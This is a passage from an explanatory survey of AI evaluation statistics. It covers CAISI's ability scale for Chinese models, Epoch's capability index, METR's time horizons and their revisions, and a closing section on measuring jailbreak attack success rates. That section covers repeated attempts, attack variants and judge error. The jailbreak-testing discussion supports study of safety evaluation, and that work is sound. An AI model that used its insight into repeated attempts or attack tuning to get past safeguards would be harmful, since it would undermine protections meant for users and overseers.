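CAISI measures V4's lag by finding when American models reached the same level of ability, which was roughly when GPT-5 was released. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier gained about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, or 33 points a month. At that rate, V4's confidence interval of ±28 points corresponds to less than a month of progress in either direction.

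DeepSeek's results suggest that V4 is level with Opus 4.6, which would put it about 200 points higher on CAISI's scale. Sampling error can't account for a difference that large, but a different choice of benchmarks might. CAISI's published interval covers the uncertainty in one fitted scale, not the effect of changing the domains, weights or agent programs. Repeating the fit with each domain left out in turn would show how much the eight-month estimate depends on any one domain.

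The eight-month lag also isn't a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to match GPT-5.5. At 33 points a month, closing a 460-point gap would take 14 months. This is longer than eight months because the leading American score rose much faster after Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models?* also distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which evaluators can measure now, from a forward-looking gap, which they can measure only after open models catch up.

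### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI used the scale again in July 2026 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cyber ability, on which GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Separate scales can show that a model is further behind in one field than in another, which the single score for V4 could not.

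The two reports do not show that the Chinese lag shrank from eight months to six, because they used different sets of benchmarks. The July results cover four domains instead of five and omit ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly. The cyber domain gained ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The overall fit used 15 benchmarks instead of 16. A consistent comparison would place V4 and GLM-5.2 on the same fitted scale and measure both lags from it.

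Even within cybersecurity, one ability score per model may not be enough. Anthropic's Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 66% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. GPT-5.5's lead could be chance, because both CTF-Archive-Diamond scores have standard errors of almost 3 points. But Mythos Preview's lead is far too large to be chance, and if a single cyber ability determined both results, Mythos Preview should have led clearly on both benchmarks.

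The GLM-5.2 report also shows how much test conditions can matter. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A drop from 98% to 90% is about 1.7 logits, or almost 300 points on CAISI's scale, although mathematics has little influence on the overall score. CAISI also turned off the American models' system-level safeguards in capability tests so that fewer refusals would count as failures.

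Later in July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model on the cyber scale using only ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Other models' scores came from more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so Kimi K3 has a wider confidence interval. But that interval mainly reflects the small number of tasks and doesn't account for how Kimi K3 would have done at the kinds of hacking ExploitBench doesn't cover.

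A second test, a simulated attack on a company network, partly fills that gap. Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. Kimi K3 also scored higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 32% to 24%. This agreement supports the ranking, but not any exact difference in points between the models.

### Estimating a scale from a small panel

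CAISI has 35 models and far more tasks than models, whereas most exams have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions. Even if all 35 models had attempted a task, the standard error of its difficulty would be at least 1/√(35 × 0.25), or 0.34 logits, which is about 60 points. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel over a large benchmark, but they matter when an evaluator uses the estimated difficulties to fill in missing results or to choose a short test.

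Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied such cases by simulation, where the true abilities and difficulties are known. They took realistic values from six language-model benchmarks and generated results under three common item response models. They then tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods:

- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities while it estimates the items.
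- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of abilities and item parameters.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation.
- A neural pseudo-Siamese estimator trains neural networks to produce the abilities and item parameters.

Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could be too demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when the panel of models was small or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Abilities may be skewed or clustered, for instance if a panel contains several models from each of a few generations.

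CAISI's panel is small, and it may well be clustered, since it includes successive frontier models from a few companies. The simulations are therefore a reason to check CAISI's scale, but they don't show that the scale is wrong. CAISI's reports don't name the estimation method, and a well-fitted Rasch model may recover large differences in ability even if many of its difficulty estimates are inaccurate.

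Rasch's simplicity is an advantage here. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared variational inference with another estimation method on the results of about 100 models. The two methods agreed closely on Rasch difficulties, but the discriminations in more complex IRT models collapsed under variational inference. With only 35 models, CAISI would have even less data for estimating a discrimination for every task. But without discriminations, Rasch treats PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified tasks as equally good at separating models, and the results in May suggest they are not.

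### Questions that favor one model family

A scale can also mislead if some questions show DIF between model families. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether removing such questions changes rankings. They used five benchmarks and five families of open models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. The method has four steps:

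1. They split the models into two halves by owner, so that no owner's models appear in both.
2. In one half, they estimate several abilities for each model and measure how much each question still favors some families over others.
3. Within each group of questions on a similar subject and of similar difficulty, they keep the half with the smallest family differences. They reweight the questions so that each group counts as much as before.
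4. They score the models in the other half on these questions, then swap the halves and repeat.

They looked at pairs of models from different families and owners whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other. Shortening any test would reverse the order of some of these pairs, so they also drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same length and mix as the shortened test.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on questions with small family differences | Reversed on random questions (median) |
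|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, removing the questions on which families differed most reversed the order of far more nearly tied pairs than removing questions at random. The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switched places. No family gained consistently across benchmarks.

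Family differences don't explain all the extra reversals, because near-tied pairs within one family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often on the same four benchmarks than with random questions. Zheng and Yang found an additional 7 to 18 points for pairs from different families. The size of the main result also depended on how they adjusted for ability: with a more direct multidimensional item response model, the excess on the four benchmarks was 7.5 to 23.1 points instead of 16.9 to 28.6.

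Removing the affected questions doesn't necessarily make the test fairer. A question may favor a family of models because they have a real skill that the ability adjustment missed, and removing it would hide that skill. Two AI annotators compared 250 of the affected questions with similar unaffected ones and found no broad difference in content that both could confirm.

Zheng and Yang studied fixed questions and open models, so their percentages don't transfer directly to CAISI's agent tasks. Still, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 460 points, which is far from a near-tie, and nothing in their results suggests that this gap would disappear. The eight-month figure is more sensitive to the choice of tasks, because it depends on which earlier American model V4 nearly ties with. If different tasks put V4 clearly above or below GPT-5, the number of months would change too.

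## Joining tests over time: Epoch's capability index and METR's time horizon

To express V4's lag in months, CAISI had to put models released at different times on one scale. This is harder over longer periods, because models start scoring near the top of a benchmark and testers switch to a harder one. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on the knowledge test MMLU, and the newsletter Understanding AI notes that differences within that range could be noise. A harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, came out in early 2025, and the best model at the time scored 13.4%. Plotting scores from the two tests as one curve would show a steep drop during a period when models were improving rapidly.

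Few models are tested on both an old benchmark and its successor, because an early model would score close to zero on the new one and a recent model would pass nearly everything on the old one. Scores on composite indexes are also hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organization, rescales its index whenever it revises its benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) therefore fits its own item response model to the organization's scores to get a consistent series.

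Two well-known attempts to chart AI progress over several years link their tests differently. The research group Epoch AI links benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on each task and treats the time as the task's difficulty.

### Epoch's capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It predicts a model's average score on a whole benchmark:

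score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the 2PL formula with a benchmark in place of a single question. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The score climbs from near zero to near 100% over a short range of capability if the questions are all about equally hard, and climbs slowly if some are easy and others very hard.

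Ho and colleagues worked with average scores, so they could include benchmarks for which nobody has published models' answers to individual questions. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and fitted the curves by least squares. They set the scale's zero point and unit by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

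Models with scores on several benchmarks serve as the anchors. Ho and colleagues exclude any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. An old benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 2 can illustrate how the link works.

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | not tested | 0.5 |
| Second | 88% | 12% | 1.0 |
| Third | 95% | 27% | 1.5 |
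| Fourth | not tested | 73% | 2.5 |

The scores on the old benchmark give the capabilities of the first three models. The second and third models' scores on the new benchmark then imply that it has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2, which puts the fourth model's capability at 2.5. The first model's score on the old benchmark and the fourth model's score on the new one are both 73%, but their capabilities are two units apart.

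The link is sensitive to small errors when the anchors score near the bottom of the new benchmark. If the second model had scored 8% there instead of 12%, the new benchmark's estimated slope would be 2.9, its difficulty 1.85 and the fourth model's capability 2.2, which is 0.3 units lower. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The estimates should improve as stronger models are tested on those benchmarks, but by then developers will want to compare models on even newer ones.

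### How fast capability has risen

By this measure, the best available models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of a given capability. Their central estimate is a sixfold reduction, but the estimates ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they used to relate capability to computing power.

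They then looked for a change in the growth rate. The best fit with one break placed the break in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. The method also produces many false positives, detecting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI warns that these measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

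A claim about the pace of progress depends on the spacing of the scale as well as the order of the models on it. Stretching the top of the scale would make steady progress look like an acceleration without changing any ranking. On Epoch's scale, the spacing at the top depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on the hardest benchmarks' slopes, which are the least certain. The conclusion that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 is therefore safer than the conclusion that progress has nearly doubled in speed.

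This matters for a prominent recent finding from METR. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). Part of the evidence is progress on the ECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This makes it hard for outsiders to check how much the estimate depends on the upper end of the scale.

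A single capability score also hides differences between developers' models. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. If testers add more programming benchmarks, Claude models' scores will rise even if the models haven't changed.

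### Benchmarks that count twice

Ho and colleagues admit a related flaw. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit treats each half as a full benchmark, which doubles the weight of the same questions without adding any information. Fitting individual questions, as CAISI does, avoids this only if the weights don't depend on how testers group the questions into benchmarks.

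Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, try to correct for such redundancy. They fit a curve to each benchmark, much as Ho and colleagues do, but give less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resemble many others. The distance d between the text embeddings of two descriptions measures how different they are. The crowding around benchmark i is

ρ_i = sum over all benchmarks j of exp(−d_ij² / 2h²),

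where h sets how close two descriptions have to be to count as neighbors. The benchmark's weight is proportional to 1/ρ_i. The sum includes the benchmark itself, so an isolated one has a crowding of 1. Two identical entries with no other neighbors have a crowding of 2 each, so together they count as much as one isolated benchmark.

Lin and Lin tested this on 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They added copies of existing benchmarks, with the same scores, and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. Models moved an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with the new weights. Some movement remains because adding copies also reduces the weight of other benchmarks with similar descriptions.

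The correction can backfire when developers report different benchmarks. If four nearly identical benchmarks each get a quarter of the normal weight, the group counts fully for a model with scores on all four, but only a quarter as much for a model with a score on just one. Lin and Lin therefore also tried computing the crowding separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores on, and this removed the problem in their controlled tests.

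The new weights made the ranking more stable but not more accurate. Lin and Lin used the fitted abilities to predict how models would rank on 50 benchmarks withheld from the fit. The average correlation was 0.839 with the new weights and 0.840 with equal ones. Including more benchmarks did help, since the correlation was only 0.804 when the fit used just ten well-known ones. This is a reason to keep overlapping benchmarks and reduce their weight instead of deleting them. But descriptions are an imperfect guide to redundancy, since two sets of programming tasks can have similar descriptions and still provide independent evidence.

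### METR's time horizon

METR's method takes difficulty from people instead of from AI results. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task while it times them, and it averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. For each AI model, it then fits a logistic curve:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t),

where t is the human time in minutes. The model's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve predicts an even chance of success, or 2^(α/β). With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. On a task that takes people twice as long, the model's chance of success would be 35%. Its 80% horizon would be only 26 minutes.

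In item response terms, the logarithm of human time replaces the estimated difficulty, and the slope β belongs to the AI model instead of the task. This is an attractive solution to the linking problem because, if human time measures difficulty correctly, timing people on the new tasks is enough to place those tasks on the scale, and no AI model has to take both the old and the new tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. The horizon doesn't describe what an employee who knows the project could do in two hours, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers with little background knowledge of the task.

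How long a task takes people also explains only part of how difficult it is for an AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's first version of the test. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the time people need were all that mattered, it would have passed each of these tasks roughly half the time. A model's horizon therefore depends on which tasks of each length METR includes.

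### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the others. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, but its comparison gives both the old and new estimates for only the seven below.

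| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests, but this made little difference. It ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, and the horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 116 and 119 for o3. METR attributes most of the changes in the table to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

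Progress seems faster in version 1.1 because the oldest models' horizons became shorter and the newer ones' became longer. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days instead of every 165. METR describes this as about 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, so the growth rate is 26% higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and considers the new suite an improvement. If human time captured difficulty completely, replacing the tasks would have changed the horizons only by chance.

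### Costa's audit of the revision

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether the revision had only shifted METR's scale or had also stretched it. He took seven AI systems with horizons in both versions and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂(new horizon) = intercept + slope × log₂(old horizon)

A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon had changed by the same factor and doubling times had stayed the same. Costa's slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. The same calculation on the seven pairs in the table above gives about 1.26, within that interval.

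Because the slope is 1.206, two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 2 in version 1.0 would differ by a factor of 2.3 in version 1.1. This wider spacing alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which accounts for most of the drop to 131. The slope doesn't show which version is right, but a forecaster who joins old horizons to new ones without converting them would mix two scales. METR did something similar when it calculated the trend since 2019, using version 1.0 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it had no version 1.1 horizons for them. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but this agreement is less reassuring because METR had not re-estimated the oldest points.

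The evidence for a stretch is fairly weak, because the lower end of Costa's interval is close to 1. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on any one system. But his method treats the old horizons as exact, although they have wide margins of error. He presents it as a diagnostic, not a full linking model.

Seven systems are enough to reliably detect a stretch only if it is about 25% or larger. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 common systems, if they were as noisy and as spread out as these seven. METR re-estimated fewer than half that many. It could reduce the number needed by choosing common systems with a wider range of horizons, which would estimate the slope more precisely.

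Whether a revision stretches a scale also depends on the unit. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in percentage points. Logarithms are the natural choice for time horizons because METR also uses them for growth rates.

Costa is also concerned that the evidence on progress comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in his collection, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. An error in its tasks or timings would therefore affect most of that evidence, and repeating the analysis on the same data could not reveal it.

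### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve that had the same shape for every AI model, and the curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

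The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour, so the models released between them crossed this flat stretch. Even if their ability rose steadily, their horizons would have grown unusually fast there. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration since 2024. It can't directly explain the acceleration on Epoch's scale, which doesn't use human times. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they recommend publishing horizons together with the curve that relates human time to AI difficulty.

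The human times are also uncertain. People typically made about four attempts at each task, and for 29% of the tasks METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

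Doubling times are more robust because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If the most skilled people tended to work on the hardest tasks, METR's times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would underestimate how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

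### BRIDGE: from AI results to human time

Timing skilled people is expensive, especially on tasks that take days. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, reverse METR's procedure by estimating difficulty from AI results and converting it to human time:

1. They fit a 2PL model to the passes and failures of many AI models on METR's 170 original tasks and on other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the hacking test Cybench. This puts all the tasks on one scale of difficulty. About half of the possible combinations of model and task have a result.
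2. On METR's tasks, where human times are known, they fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time.
3. They use that line to convert the difficulty of tasks from other benchmarks into an estimated human time.
4. They convert each AI model's ability in the same way. This gives its 50% time horizon, because ability equals difficulty at an even chance of success.

Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task two units harder than a one-hour task would take a person about five hours. An AI model that gained one unit of ability would have a horizon 2.26 times as long. Liu and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, which corresponds to a gain of 1.7 units of ability a year.

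That is close to METR's original estimate of seven months, and Liu and colleagues describe the result as independent validation. It is only partly independent, because the conversion relies on METR's tasks, results and human times. A systematic error in those times would carry over to every benchmark that BRIDGE converts.

Difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. The relationship is strong, but the tasks ranged from single actions on a computer to long research projects. Over such a wide range, a straight line can fit well overall and still miss a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found. BRIDGE also can't reliably estimate a task's difficulty unless at least some AI models solve it, so Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved. The method can therefore spare researchers from timing people on tasks near the current frontier,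 but it can't estimate how long a person would take on a task that no model can solve.

Ho and colleagues made a similar conversion for Epoch's scale. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizons, which gives

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours, between METR's two estimates of 138 and 214 minutes. If capability rose by 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons.

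### Horizons longer than the tasks

Version 1.1 soon became too easy. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are more often guesses. When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate where its curve falls to 50%, so small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curves. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less, so it changed the trend as well as the level.

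In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR released new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

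That is about 110 days, compared with 131 days in version 1.1 for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These figures cover different periods and tasks, so they can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Finding out would require checking for another stretch using models with horizons on both suites, and Costa's calculation suggests that a handful of models would be too few.

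For the update, METR also tested work that requires judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were nonetheless "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. These tasks may take a person no longer than many programming tasks that the same models pass, so human time alone would not have predicted the failures.

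The same gap appears in data from AI companies. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% time horizons inferred from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on internal work. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

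If the gap were a constant factor, the horizons would misdescribe real work, but the doubling time would be unaffected because the factor cancels out. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but if the difference persists, a doubling time measured on self-contained tasks would overstate how fast models are improving at the work companies give them.

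## Attack success rates from different sets of harmful prompts

Many safety tests measure how often a model does something it should refuse to do. Testers called a *red team* try to provoke the forbidden behavior, and the *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of their attempts that succeed. If the rate drops from one version of a model to the next, the new version may be safer, but the rate also drops if the new prompts are easier to refuse, a stricter judge decides what counts as a success, or the red team gets fewer tries per request.

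Developers change their safety tests between versions. In the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI explains that older models had nearly reached the top score on its standard tests, so it now uses conversations "deliberately created to be difficult". Anthropic (2026) added harder tests of safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company updated one set of test conversations for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests is much stronger if both models were given the same requests and scored by the same judge.

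### What a success rate estimates

A typical test has four steps:

1. The testers choose a set of goals, each of which is a harmful request.
2. The red team turns each goal into one or more prompts, and the model responds.
3. A judge marks each response as a success or a failure for the red team. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.
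4. The testers combine the results for each goal. Many count a goal as achieved if at least one response succeeded, and report the share of goals achieved.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an unknown probability. That probability is defined by the distribution the goals come from, the criterion for success, and the test conditions, such as the red team's resources and the model's settings. They argue that two rates are comparable if the probabilities behind them are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its own probability accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, regardless of how many patients it had.

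A published comparison of two attack methods has a similar mismatch. It reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first method got 392 responses per goal and needed only one to succeed, while the second got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. The two rates therefore can't show which method is more effective.

### Repeated attempts and the spread of difficulty

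If a prompt has a chance p of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The effect of extra attempts on the overall rate depends on how p varies between prompts. In all three cases below, the average chance of success on a single attempt is 10%.

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | At least one of ten | All ten |
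|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every prompt | 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 20% on half the prompts, 0% on the rest | 10% | 45% | almost 0% |
| 100% on a tenth of the prompts, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last column uses the rule in *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a prompt as a success only if every attempt succeeds. This rule measures how reliable an attack is, and its rate cannot rise as attempts are added.

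Whether a new version looks safer can therefore depend on how many attempts are allowed per prompt. Suppose the old version always complies with a fifth of the prompts and never with the rest, while the new version complies 10% of the time on every prompt. The attack success rate drops from 20% to 10% with one attempt per prompt, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from 20% to 65%.

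Chouldechova and colleagues observed such a change in spread in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. They tested Llama 2 13B Chat under 49 combinations of settings that control how it picks words, sampling 49 responses to each prompt under each combination. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, the settings that make responses most random. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others. A prompt with a 2% chance of success per response has a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 responses.

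They also tested repetition by itself. On 160 unmodified prompts from an earlier study, the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat gave at least one successful response for 50 to 83% of the prompts. That study had reported 31% for this model with one response per prompt, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attack's apparent advantage could come from the extra tries.

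The spread in difficulty also seems to matter for newer models. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that one kind of attack on Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. Some targets must have been much harder than others, or repeated attempts on the same target tended to fail together.

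Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread directly. They assume that the chances of success on different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from n attempts per goal. The predicted rate for a larger number of attempts N is

rate(N) = 1 − (1 − rate(n)) × (n/N)^α,

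where α is smaller when more goals have chances close to zero. If 80% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 90% should succeed within 1,000. In tests on 159 goals, with twelve combinations of attack method, model and judge, the average error in predicting the 1,000-attempt rate from 100 attempts was 1.7 percentage points. It was 12.0 points for a simpler method that treats any goal without a success in the first 100 attempts as impossible.

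The ranking of two attack methods can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted curve applies only to the goals, attack method, model and judge that produced it.

Testers can give an attack more chances to succeed by varying its settings as well as by repeating it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 versions of one attack on the same 100 prompts. The best version succeeded on 81% of the prompts, about five times the average, and each prompt worked with at least one version. A tester could therefore report a success rate of roughly 16%, 81% or 100% for the same model, depending on whether they average across versions, use the best version, or count a prompt as a success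 if any version works.

### Judges that make different mistakes

If a judge recognizes a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, the expected success rate for one attempt is

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so it reports a rate of 46%. For the second, it detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so it reports 60%. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

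False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. With a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, halving the true rate from 2% to 1% would lower the reported rate only from 6.7% to 5.9%. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless responses and its errors were independent, 100 attempts at each goal would lead it to count about 63% of goals as successes, even if the model never did anything harmful.

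Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. They counted a request as a success if its 100 answers produced at least one, with these results:

| Judge | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with a scoring guide | 50% |
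| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

With one answer per request, the attack success rate was 0% according to all three automated judges. The phrase list counts any answer without a listed refusal as a success, even an incoherent one, so it exaggerated the effect of repetition. The other results still suggest that a single refusal was a poor predictor of what the model would do if asked again.

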